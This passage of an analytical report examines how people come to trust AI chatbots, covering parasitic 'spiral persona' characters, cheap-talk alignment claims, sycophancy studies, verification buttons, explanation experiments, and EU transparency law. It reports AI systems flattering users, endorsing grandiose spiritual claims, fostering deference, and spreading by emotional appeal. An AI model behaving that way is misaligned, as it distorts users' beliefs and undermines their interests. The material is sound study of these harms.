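Lopez looked through hundreds, possibly thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit. She did this by hand to rule out sabotage by an AI assistant. She found only a few transcripts of the conversations behind the posts, and she had no sampling frame (a list of users from which to draw cases) or control group.

Her post therefore cannot show how common spiral personas were. People who kept a character private or lost interest after a day would not appear in it, and accounts that posted constantly would be easy to find. She also lists traits that seemed to predict involvement, including heavy cannabis use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism. To establish that any of these was a risk factor, she would have needed to know how common it was among similar GPT-4o users who did not get involved.

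The commenter nostalgebraist questioned Lopez's claim that most cases were parasitic. She bases it mainly on the characters reinforcing users' false beliefs, but she writes little about what the users believed. Someone who posts a character's appeals for help because they think it is conscious and in distress may just be acting out of misguided altruism. Nostalgebraist compared her post to a description of Christians' behaviour that never mentions their beliefs.

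Lopez replied that she had not wanted to expose individuals or psychoanalyse strangers. She had tried writing that most instances were not harmful, but "couldn't honestly say that". She also argued that a user's good motives don't make a character less parasitic. Her reticence is understandable, but it means readers cannot check her most important judgement.

A pseudonymous essay, *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026), praises her cataloguing but disputes her inference from the similarities between characters. Many characters used the word "ache", apparently for their lack of continuity between chats, and Lopez thought this might be a sign of real experience. The essay objects that the reports were not independent, because the models had learned from largely the same text and users had passed seeds and posts around. It proposes putting neutral questions about the gaps between chats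 to models from before the boom.

The same objection applies when characters claim to be one with their users. A thousand characters making this claim may provide little more evidence than one.

### Goodwill and what spreads

Some of the characters may be as friendly as they sound. Lopez takes this possibility seriously and says a few cases looked to her like unusual but not unhealthy friendships. Others who have developed her analogy with parasites argue that even sincere goodwill would not show that a character is safe.

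They distinguish the character in one chat from the pattern it belongs to, which includes seeds, saved text, and ideas that pass between people and models. Patterns that lead users to share them become more common, whether or not they benefit those users.

Suppose 100 people try each of two seeds. One produces a pleasant character that helps with their shopping, and nobody shares it. The other produces an affectionate character that says it dreads being forgotten. Thirty of its users post the seed, and each post attracts five more people, so the seed gains 150 new users. The affection helped the seed spread, but we can't tell from this what happened to the users' sleep, work or friendships, even if the character had feelings and meant what it said.

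The comparison with evolution may be weak, because companies train models deliberately and people can edit seeds for a purpose. A pattern might also spread because it helps people. Either way, how users are doing is much better evidence of a character's effect on them than its kind words are.

### "Because we are aligned"

A chatbot might tell the traveller, "I recommend the Harbour because we are aligned," without saying what they are aligned on. She might care about price, quiet, or supporting a family business, and the chatbot's recommendations might suit one of these preferences but not the others.

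Testing the claim would require naming the values, choosing a way to measure the match and deciding what result would count against it. For example, the chatbot's maker could claim that, on at least 80% of trips, travellers prefer the chatbot's hotel to the one they would have picked themselves. "We are aligned" is much harder to disprove, because if she dislikes the Harbour, the chatbot can always reply that she has not yet understood what she really wants.

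According to Lopez, users who broke away from spiral personas most often did so because of "a lie too blatant". Users cannot catch a chatbot in such a lie if it makes only vague claims about union or alignment.

Even a company with access to its users' conversations may find alignment hard to measure. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude to find out whether it had led people to hold inaccurate beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. They could mostly measure only the potential for these outcomes, because conversations often don't reveal what users value or what they do afterwards.

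A chatbot and a user can also come to agree without the chatbot serving the user's interests. The chatbot can adopt whatever opinions the user expresses, which makes it appear aligned with everybody, or the user can adopt the chatbot's opinions. Lopez describes accounts whose posts about earlier interests gave way to posts about the AI. If a researcher measured those users' values afterwards, they might seem to match the chatbot's very well. A fair test would record users' values before they met the character and later ask whether they were glad of any change.

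### Why the claim is cheap talk

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that take no money or effort to send and that the listener cannot verify. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from such messages when the speaker knows more than the listener and has different interests.

Their standard example applies to the traveller. The city's hotels lie on a scale from 0, the cheapest, to 1, the most expensive. The best hotel for her is at a point t, which is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale. Only the chatbot knows t. It earns commission, so it prefers her to book a hotel at t + b, where b measures the conflict of interest. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the hotel she books and the one that side prefers.

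If b is 0, the chatbot can tell her exactly where to book and she can believe it. If b is 0.1, exact advice no longer works, because the chatbot would gain by exaggerating and she would have to allow for that. But two vague messages can still be honest:

- "Book something cheap" when t is below 0.3. She books at 0.15, the middle of that range.
- "Book something better" when t is above 0.3. She books at 0.65.

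When t is 0.3, the chatbot would like her to book at 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65. If t is lower, it prefers that she book at 0.15, and if t is higher, at 0.65, so it never gains by sending the wrong message. In general, the dividing line is at 1/2 − 2b. Once b reaches 1/4, the line is at zero or below, and she can learn nothing about t from the chatbot's messages.

So cheap talk can be informative, but the model assumes that the traveller knows b. "We are aligned" is a claim that b is small, and a chatbot with a large b has at least as much to gain from being believed. If only aligned systems made the claim and users trusted it, the maker of an unaligned system could win the same trust by adding the sentence. The claim would then have a likelihood ratio of one in the earlier test, because it would no longer distinguish aligned systems from unaligned ones.

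A language model need not plan any of this. Training may teach a chatbot to say the sentence because users rate it well, or a product manager may add it because it sells hotel rooms, whether or not it is true. A model might also be sincere, in whatever sense a model can be, but the sentence would still be equally common in good and bad systems.

### What could support it

A claim is better evidence when an unaligned system would lose more by making it. Suppose a booking site earns $50 per booking and promises to pay the traveller $200 if the hotel does not suit her. If 90% of its recommendations suit travellers, the promise costs an average of $20 per booking and leaves the site $30. If only 40% do, the promise costs $120 and the site loses $70 per booking, so it couldn't afford to keep making the promise.

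The guarantee would have to be enforceable, and a company with enough money might accept losses for a while to attract customers. The guarantee would also show only that the site's hotels tend to suit people, which is a narrower claim than "we are aligned" but is what the traveller needs to know.

Advice that goes against the adviser's interests can also be informative. A company that profits from long conversations has less reason to build a chatbot that suggests calling a friend instead. One instance of such advice is weak evidence, though, because an adviser can give up something small to gain trust before asking for something large.

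Researchers can also change what the company stands to gain while keeping the customer's needs the same. Wu and colleagues came close to this by choosing airline sponsors at random. If a model kept recommending the cheaper of two similar flights whichever airline was paying, that would be evidence that it served the customer, at least when booking flights. A user cannot run this test in a single conversation, and a result for flights would reveal little about advice on leaving a spouse.

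### Goodwill and shared values as grounds for trust

In a 1995 model of trust at work, Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman proposed that people judge others on their ability, benevolence and integrity. Benevolence means wanting to do good to the person who trusts you, apart from any profit. Integrity means following principles that the person finds acceptable. "We are aligned" suggests both benevolence and integrity, but it gives no information about ability, and a well-meaning adviser who lacks ability can still give bad advice.

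Research on value similarity fits this model. Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Roth (2000) found that people trusted those responsible for technologies such as nuclear power more when they saw them as sharing their values. In an experiment by Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman (2021), 89 people worked through a hostage-rescue scenario with five simulated agents, whose values resembled theirs to different degrees. Participants trusted an agent more when they rated its values as closer to their own. Of the experiments discussed here, this one comes closest to testing alignment claims, but it examined perceived similarity, not the effect of a chatbot claiming to be aligned.

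Researchers could test the claim directly with a fairly simple experiment. They would show two groups the same recommendations, some good and some bad, add "because we are aligned" for one group, and compare how often each group followed the good and the bad advice. None of the studies below did this; they tested agreement, warmth, or descriptions of AI in general.

### Agreement and trust

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied what happens when an AI takes the user's side in a personal conflict. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

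They then ran two experiments with a total of 1,604 people. In the first, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read an AI's verdict on their behaviour. In the second, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The AI either told participants that they were in the right or told them that they were in the wrong. These are the differences between the approving AI and the disapproving one:

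| What participants reported | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |

The questions about morals covered the AI's integrity and goodwill, which are close to two of Mayer's three grounds for trust. So people were slightly more inclined to think the AI meant well if it had taken their side. They had little reason to think so, because the researchers had instructed the chatbot in the second experiment to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" whatever the user had done. Participants called this chatbot "objective" and "fair" about as often as they did the disapproving one.

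The experiments had no group with a neutral AI. The disapproving chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so some of the difference in trust may come from people's dislike of being condemned.

In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Ben Tappin, one of the researchers behind the political persuasion experiments described earlier, responds to a later version of the study in the journal *Science*. He points out that the study compared AI advice with advice from strangers on Reddit and advice columnists. Someone without a chatbot might instead have talked to a spouse or a friend, who could be just as flattering, or more so. The study shows that an approving chatbot has different effects from a disapproving one, but researchers would need to know what chatbots replace to find out whether they do harm overall.

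This objection mostly concerns harm. The study still shows that people trusted an AI that approved of them more than one that condemned them, though it does not show whether they would trust the approving AI more than a friend.

### Warmth can work against agreement

Agreement seems to build less trust when it comes with praise. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot. It either adopted their opinion or kept presenting both sides, and its tone was either complimentary or neutral. Participants then rated how authentic it seemed, by answering questions such as whether it was only pretending in order to please them. These are the average ratings on a seven-point scale:

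| Chatbot's tone | Presented both sides | Adopted the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |
| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 |

Agreement made the chatbot seem more authentic when its tone was neutral, but less authentic when it also gave compliments, perhaps because people recognised flattery. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant (p = 0.033). But the standard errors suggest that neither effect was clearly distinguishable from chance on its own, although the paper calls the effect with compliments significant. The evidence about trust is also indirect, because it comes from a statistical model that estimates how much of the effect on authenticity carries over to trust.

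Cheng and colleagues got a similar result in their experiment with imagined conflicts, where some of the AI's replies sounded machine-like and others sounded like a close friend. Their coefficients imply that approval raised moral trust by about 0.6 points on a 0-to-7 scale when the reply sounded machine-like, and had almost no effect when it sounded friendly.

If this pattern holds, a chatbot that calmly agrees with its users may mislead them more easily than one that gushes. The pattern would also make the spiral personas harder to explain, since many of their users enjoyed a great deal of both warmth and agreement. But people who choose to spend months with such a character may respond differently from strangers in a ten-minute study.

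### Presenting chatbots as companions

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments. In the first, 470 people watched a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or watched no video. Those who saw the companion video attributed more mental capacities to the models, such as having intentions.

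People who saw the companion video did not trust the models more than people who saw the video about tools. Their average trust in the models' output was 4.31 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.77 for the tool video. In the second experiment, 604 people answered factual questions with help from a fictional AI that was wrong half the time. People who had seen the companion video gave the same answer as the AI 76.6% of the time, compared with 74.4% for the tool video and 75.8% for no video. These differences could easily have been due to chance.

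A narrator, not the chatbot, gave the companion message, and the questions were about facts such as how long food takes to reach the stomach. The result therefore doesn't show what happens when a chatbot calls itself someone's partner and then advises them on their marriage. It does suggest that people can come to believe an AI has a mind without relying on it more.

### Conversations outside the laboratory

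Sharma and colleagues studied ordinary use in 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai. To protect users' privacy, a tool analysed the text so that the researchers did not have to read it. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, which appeared in fewer than 1,500 conversations, or less than one in a thousand. Rates were substantially higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

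Some of these conversations resembled the ones Lopez describes. Claude endorsed users' grandiose claims about their spiritual identity with emphatic words such as "CONFIRMED". Some users also treated it as a superior, calling it "Master" or "guru", asking its permission for everyday decisions and telling it "you know better than me". The study documents flattery and deference but does not examine claims of alignment separately, so it cannot show whether such claims caused either.

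The researchers also studied a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate. They found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. Such conversations also seemed to become more common after May 2025. The researchers do not know why, but different kinds of people may have begun to leave ratings.

Companies can use ratings like these to train their models, which could teach the models to have more conversations of the same kind. A rating also records only what the user thought at the time. Some users who sent messages that Claude had written for them later regretted it, using phrases such as "it wasn't me".

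## Reasons users can check: a health chatbot with a verification button

A user who doubts a chatbot's claim can question the chatbot, as Allan Brooks did, or look for evidence elsewhere. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify* (2026), tested whether an option to check the answer would make people more sceptical of false information. They asked 477 people to try a chatbot described as a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a list, and it replied with false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

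Some people got a conversational assistant and others a flat one. According to Digital Trends' *AI chatbots can mislead you, but a simple habit can help you*, the conversational version made small talk, remembered details and typed out its replies gradually, while the flat one gave instant, impersonal answers. The researchers also varied the means of checking. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, lists four versions:

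- no means of checking
- a small icon warning that the information might be wrong
- a button that people could press to see whether evidence supported the reply
- a button that they had to press before they could continue

People found the false information more credible when the assistant was conversational. The warning icon was not enough to change this, and Digital Trends reports that seeing a button without pressing it had almost no effect. Trust fell only among people who pressed one. When people were free to choose, about half skipped the check.

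Liao and Sundar think the conversational style raised trust by weakening people's "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements. In an earlier conference abstract, with the same design and number of participants, they instead attributed the increase to social presence, the feeling of being with somebody. Both may play a part, but the evidence that the style raised trust is stronger than the evidence for either explanation.

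Because every reply was false, anything that lowered trust counted as an improvement. A button that made people suspicious of all health information would have done just as well as one that helped them tell true claims from false ones. The experiment would have needed some true replies to distinguish between these effects. The participants also had little reason to spend time checking, because they were rating a claim from a list of sample questions rather than deciding how to treat their own cancer.

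### Who presses the button

People who choose to check a claim may have doubted it already. Suppose half the people who see an optional button doubt the ginger claim and rate its credibility at 2 out of 7, while the other half rate it at 5. If only the doubters press the button, their ratings will be three points lower than everyone else's, even if pressing it changes nobody's mind.

The compulsory button avoids this problem because people were randomly assigned to it. Comparing everyone in that group with everyone who had no button gives a fair estimate of the effect of checking. The optional button shows how many people check when they don't have to. If the four groups were about equal in size, roughly 120 people had the optional button and about 60 pressed it.

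Other research suggests that people who check do differ from people who don't. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six difficult factual questions and showed them a chatbot's answer to each, three right and three wrong. One question was which animals, apart from primates, first showed that they recognised themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, and the chatbot's wrong answer was Asian elephants. People could use a web search button below the chat or any other source, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

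Whether people checked depended mainly on their existing views of chatbots, such as how much they trusted them, and less on the answer itself. Some people always checked, in some cases because they wrongly assumed the questions were too hard for a chatbot. Others never saw a need to. People also agreed more with wrong answers from a chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis than with those from a neutral one.

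Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the questions, so people's experience in the experiment could have influenced how much they trusted the chatbot. They also removed people who agreed with the chatbot every time and finished in under five minutes. This was a sensible way to exclude people who weren't trying, but it may also have excluded some who trusted the chatbot completely, so the study may understate overreliance.

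Checking did not always help either. People who consulted another AI source tended to be more accurate, but people who used ordinary web search did not. The design of the questions may explain this. Yazan and colleagues wrote most of them so that sources conflicted, and they used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. Someone who searched the web could easily find the same mistake and take it as confirmation.

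They also describe a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people answered medical questions with an AI's help and could look things up elsewhere. Web searches reduced blind agreement and made people more accurate, but people with the AI still did worse overall than people without it.

A reminder to check may not prompt the people who need it. In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026) ran a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of an item at once to find which ones affect people's choices. Cues to verify did not make people more likely to check. People were more likely to check when they already doubted the information, and less likely when it came from a highly credible source. Knor and colleagues warn that such cues might even reduce scrutiny. One possible reason is that a "verify" button makes an answer look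 as though it would hold up if checked.

If doubt leads people to check, an optional button mostly helps people who were already wary. Someone who believes the ginger claim has little reason to press the button, even though they would benefit most from doing so.

### A maze and a diagnosis

Even a user who wants to check a recommendation needs a reason that contains something she can verify. Fok and Weld judge explanations by whether they let people verify the answer. They compare the tasks where explanations do this to a class of computer science problems that are slow to solve but quick to check.

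Suppose a person has 100 mazes to solve. She can solve 80 of them alone, and an AI's proposed routes work in 70. She traces each proposed route with a finger, accepts the 70 that work, and tries the other 30 mazes herself. If she solves those at her usual rate of 80%, she gets 24 of them right, for a total of 94. That is more than either she or the AI could solve alone, even though the AI is worse at mazes than she is.

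Suppose a doctor diagnoses 100 patients from scans. She is right about 80 of them by herself, and the AI is right about 70. For each patient, the AI highlights the part of the scan that most influenced its answer. The doctor can confirm that there is a dark patch where the AI has highlighted one, but she can't tell from this whether the patch is a tumour. If the highlights look equally convincing when the AI is wrong, and she has no other sign of which cases to doubt, she can only choose how often to defer. The more often she defers, the further her average will fall from 80 correct diagnoses towards 70.

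A highlight can sometimes expose a bad diagnosis. If an AI system bases a finding of lung cancer on a mark outside the lung, the doctor has good reason to doubt it. Fok and Weld give two reasons why this seldom helps. The AI can be wrong for a reason that looks sensible, which hides the error. It can also be right for a silly reason, and the doctor may then reject a correct diagnosis. Even if she avoids that mistake, she still has to make the diagnosis from scratch, so the AI has saved her no time.

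Whether users can check a reason also depends on the question. A drawn route proves that a maze has a way out, but not that the exit it reaches is the nearest of three. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest route to each exit to check that. Similarly, a traveller who asks a chatbot for the cheapest of three hotels can check the answer if it lists all three prices, but not if it gives only the price of the hotel it recommends.

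The person also needs enough knowledge to recognise a good answer. Fok and Weld draw on research into group problem solving, in which a member who has the right answer can demonstrate it to the others only if they share a system such as algebra, have enough information, and know enough to recognise the solution. Tracing a line through a maze takes almost no knowledge, but many of the people who judged exam answers in Palod's experiment could follow single steps without being able to tell whether the steps together solved the problem.

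### The price of a check

Fok and Weld cite a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which an AI highlighted paths through mazes, and people working with it did better than either could alone. Few explanations settle a question as clearly as a route through a maze, but Fok and Weld conclude from the study that an explanation can be useful if it only makes checking easy enough. They suggest that highlighting nine-tenths of the route might be almost as good as highlighting all of it.

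People who skip the check may not be careless, because whether it is worthwhile depends partly on how long it takes. Suppose checking a claim takes three minutes and a person values her time at $20 an hour, so each check costs her a dollar. If the chatbot is wrong 5% of the time and a mistake would cost her $10, a check that always catches the mistake saves her an average of 50 cents, so she is right to skip it. If a better explanation cuts the check to one minute, it costs her about 33 cents and becomes worth doing. For a claim about cancer treatment, a three-minute check would be worth doing even if the chatbot were almost always right.

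Evidence takes effort to use even when it is at hand. *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 218 people rated six job applicants using their CVs and an AI system's scores. The scores were accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. People moved away from the low scores, but those who also saw an explanation moved less far. The explanation made little difference when the scores were accurate.

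The researchers had hoped that explanations would draw attention to mismatches between a score and a CV, but the explanations seem to have made the wrong scores more convincing. Anyone could have checked a score by reading the CV and forming their own opinion, but that is most of the work the system was supposed to save. A CV also doesn't contain a "true" suitability to compare with the score.

Checking was simpler in three experiments on deleting files, with 61, 33 and 73 people. *Explanatory machine learning for justified trust in human-AI collaboration* (Göbel, Niessen and colleagues, 2022) tested Dare2Del, a program that suggests which files to delete and why. Participants did an invented job at a library that archives students' theses. One of the program's possible rules is that a PDF of a presentation can be deleted if the original PowerPoint file still exists. A user can check a reason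 like this by looking in the folder.

In all three experiments, people accepted more suggestions when the system explained them. But Göbel and colleagues conclude that people also had to be able to verify the explanations before they would trust the system. Explanations could therefore increase reliance without increasing trust, as they did for the pupils on the maths website who followed advice with an empty reason but didn't report more trust. Accepting more suggestions is an improvement only if the suggestions are good, since a deleted file, such as a thesis, may be hard to replace.

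### Explanations that help people avoid poisonous mushrooms

Some explanations improve decisions without proving anything. *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* describes three experiments by a team of computer scientists and psychologists in Austria on Forestly, an invented app that identifies mushrooms from photographs. The test is demanding because the delicious parasol mushroom can look similar to the death cap, which is deadly in a portion of about 30 grams.

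Everyone in the first two experiments saw the app's most likely species, with a percentage for each and whether it was edible. To explain the prediction, the app also showed some participants a heatmap of the parts of the photograph that influenced it and the images most similar to the photograph (its nearest neighbours).

In the first experiment, with 410 people online, those who saw the explanations were right more often about which mushrooms were safe. A lesson on how the AI worked had no significant effect. The team then built an artificial forest at an arts festival in Linz and had visitors hunt for model mushrooms. Explanations again improved decisions among the 328 visitors whose results the team used, but the team did not replicate some of the earlier results about trust.

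A third experiment, with 501 people, tested each kind of explanation separately. Nearest neighbours helped most, especially when they looked reassuring for a correct prediction or worrying for a wrong one, as expected from the likelihood ratio.

These results fit poorly with a strict version of Fok and Weld's argument, since Fok and Weld classified the nearest neighbours used in an earlier study as an explanation that doesn't enable verification. They fit better with the pair's more cautious claim that verification is a matter of degree. A mushroom hunter can compare the stem and cap in her photograph with those in the similar images in a few seconds, without knowing anything about machine learning. This gives her some independent evidence, whereas a heatmap mainly shows where the system found its own. The comparison still falls short of proof, because a reliable identification also requires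 features such as smell and consistency. Many festival visitors told the team that they had looked mostly at the similar images.

### A percentage instead of a reason

A system could also show its confidence without giving a reason. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using puzzles in which people choose which of eight pictures completes a grid of shapes.

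In the first experiment, 27 people answered each puzzle alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then saw an explanation of it. They could change their own answer each time.

| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate but no more confident, and the explanation made them more confident but no more accurate.

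In the second experiment, 100 people in five groups of 20 each solved ten puzzles. One group worked without the AI. The others saw the AI's answer to each puzzle, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heatmap or a percentage for each option. The AI was right on six of the ten puzzles. On the four it got wrong, people with written explanations found the right answer 13 times out of 80 (16.2%), compared with 30 out of 80 (37.5%) for people with percentages.

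The gap is weaker evidence against explanations than it looks. Cohen, Feng and Bloch's revised paper finds no significant differences in accuracy between the four groups that had an AI, and the differences in error recovery across those groups fall just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = .055). The abstract of an earlier version said that percentages led to significantly higher accuracy and error recovery than explanations. It also described a "Persuasion Paradox", in which fluent explanations make people more confident and more reliant on AI without reliably making them more accurate. The revised paper drops both the phrase and the claim of significance.

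The revision is right to be cautious, and the p-value is only one reason. The written explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the percentages from DCNet, a smaller system built for this kind of puzzle. The two systems made different mistakes, and Claude's may have been harder to correct. Also, "recovery" meant choosing the right picture, so someone who noticed the AI was wrong but picked another wrong picture counted as a failure. That must have happened often, because people working alone got only 24.6% right.

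People shown percentages also accepted fewer of the AI's right answers than people shown explanations (75.8% against 84.2%), which cancelled out much of their advantage. Combining the two rates gives overall accuracies of 60.5% for percentages and 57.0% for explanations. Accepting every answer would have given 60%.

Cohen and colleagues then ran a similar experiment with 80 people and logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. This time ChatGPT-5 supplied both the written explanations and the percentages, and the result reversed:

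| What people saw with the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Percentages | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

ChatGPT-5's explanations made people more likely to accept its answers and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People who read the explanations were right more often than the AI, which was right 60% of the time. Its confidence percentages were less useful. Such figures help only if they are lower for wrong answers, but ChatGPT-5's were often very high even when its answer was wrong.

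Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations in words suit verbal problems better than visual ones. Fok and Weld's argument points to a related reason. An LSAT question prints the whole argument on the page, so a reader can compare each step of the AI's explanation with it. A sentence about rotating shapes is harder to compare with a picture. But the two experiments also used different AI models, so we can't tell which difference mattered. Even in the best group, people left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

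Earlier studies also don't consistently favour either percentages or explanations. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal and colleagues had people judge beer reviews with an AI's help. They were 89% accurate when they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, better than the AI alone (84%) or people alone (82%). Accuracy was similar when they also saw an explanation of the AI's answer. These explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites one study in which information about uncertainty improved people's decisions and another in which explanations did not.

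### What each remedy costs

All of these remedies ask something of the user, and each leaves some mistakes in place:

| Remedy | Cost to the user | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|
| Warning icon | A glance | It gives her nothing to check the answer with |
| Optional button | A click and some reading, when she chooses | People who feel no doubt may not press it |
| Compulsory button | The same effort for every answer, including the right ones | Errors in the evidence behind the button |
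| Confidence percentage | Very little | Mistakes the system is confident about |
| A reason she can trace, such as a route | Time, and enough knowledge to follow it | Questions that have no such proof |
| Similar examples | A careful look | Differences that the examples don't show |
| Arguments for and against | Twice the reading, and sometimes a rejected right answer | Flaws that the model fails to find |

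Of these options, only a compulsory check reaches people who feel no doubt, but it would be tiresome in ordinary use. Yazan and colleagues cite an estimate that 88% of the turns in information-seeking conversations contain a claim worth checking. People who had to press a button that often would probably learn to press it without reading the result. A designer could require the check only for claims about medicine or money, where mistakes are more harmful, but the system would then have to recognise those claims reliably.

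The check also has to be independent of the model that gave the answer. A button that only asked the same model whether it was sure would automate what Brooks did more than 50 times. A second model or a web search is more independent, though both can repeat a common error, as the web probably did for the question about mirrors. A user who relies on the button is trusting whoever chose the evidence behind it instead of the chatbot.

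Finally, users can verify a reason with the button and still not learn what caused the recommendation. With the sponsored flight to Mumbai, for example, they could confirm the arrival time without learning about the payment.

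## What transparency rules require: the Dun &amp; Bradstreet judgment and the EU AI Act

A booking site could tell customers which airlines pay it, but a company that profits from withholding such information is unlikely to disclose it unless the law requires it. European law already gives people a right to a true explanation of some automated decisions. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment, which arose from a dispute over a phone contract worth €10 a month, settled much of what that explanation must contain.

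### A phone contract in Austria

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused to give or extend a contract to a customer identified in court papers as CK. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), which had rated her as unable to afford €10 a month. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), decided the case in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

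After CK complained, the Austrian data protection authority ordered D&B to explain the logic of the assessment. D&B replied that it had already told her enough and that the rest was a trade secret. It had sent her a score and said it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian court found that this information did not let her understand how D&B had arrived at the score.

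The explanation may also have been false. The score D&B sent CK showed very good credit, but the assessment behind the refusal put her below the level needed for a cheap phone contract. The Vienna court that later heard the case saw clear signs that the score and the assessment did not match.

CK had won, but D&B gave her nothing more, and the City of Vienna declined to enforce the judgment because it thought D&B had done enough. She sued again. This time the Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed the minimum that D&B should disclose:

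- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value she had received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value (if everyone aged 30 to 39 counted alike, for example)

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check that all this was true, so D&B would have to provide a list of scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. If the formula did not reproduce those scores, CK would know that D&B had used a different one.

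### What the Court required

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The CJEU held that CK could demand, under this right, an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data.

The word "actually" requires a faithful explanation, so a convincing account of how credit scores usually work would not be enough. If the Vienna court confirmed that D&B had assessed her in two different ways, D&B would have to explain the assessment that counted against her and why the result differed from the one it had sent her.

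The explanation must also be short and clear enough for CK to follow. The Court held that a company cannot just hand over a complex formula or describe every step of the calculation, because neither would be intelligible. "Equal weighting" is easy to read but does not explain how her data led to a refusal. A company also cannot claim that its system is too complicated to explain. The GDPR lets people contest such decisions, which CK could hardly do without understanding the grounds for them.

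The Court suggested that the Vienna court might accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. In an invented example, an applicant misses the pass mark by 10 points. Each extra year at the same address would have earned her two points, and living in another district would have earned her 10. The company could truthfully tell her that she would have passed after five more years at her address. If it gave only that explanation, it would be hiding the effect of her district, the factor she is most likely to want to contest.

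The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must receive enough information to determine for herself whether the explanation was accurate. The CJEU answered this question together with two others, and its answer does not include such a right. She can check that the personal data D&B holds about her are correct, but the account of how D&B used them could still be false.

A data protection authority or a court may be able to check the reasons even when the person affected cannot. Austrian law had generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret, but the Court ruled out such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, which would include the expert's list of scores.

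That is a sensible way to allow checking while protecting secrets, but it is slow. More than five years passed between the Austrian judgment in CK's favour and the CJEU's ruling, and few people would spend that long in court over a phone contract.

### Advice to a person and decisions about her

The right CK used covers decisions that a system makes without meaningful human involvement and that have legal or similarly serious effects. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU held that a score can itself be such a decision. The law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that a score counts as one when another company "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to do business with someone.

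The GDPR can give people a right to a faithful reason when a system advises somebody else about them, but not when it advises them directly. A traveller who asks a chatbot for a hotel has no such right, because she decides where to book. She might have one if a landlord entered her details into the same chatbot and rejected her as a tenant because of its score.

The distinction makes some sense, since she can ignore advice and CK could not ignore a refusal. But it assumes that people weigh advice, and participants in several of the experiments above followed wrong answers most of the time.

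The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR. They were still under negotiation after the AI rules changed in summer 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Four parts of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has four provisions that bear on stated reasons. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed some of them in July 2026:

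| Article | Who benefits | What they are owed | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Everyone | Protection from seriously harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| 13 | Organisations that use high-risk systems | Information for interpreting the output | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| 50(1) | People who interact with an AI | Notice that it is an AI | 2 August 2026 |
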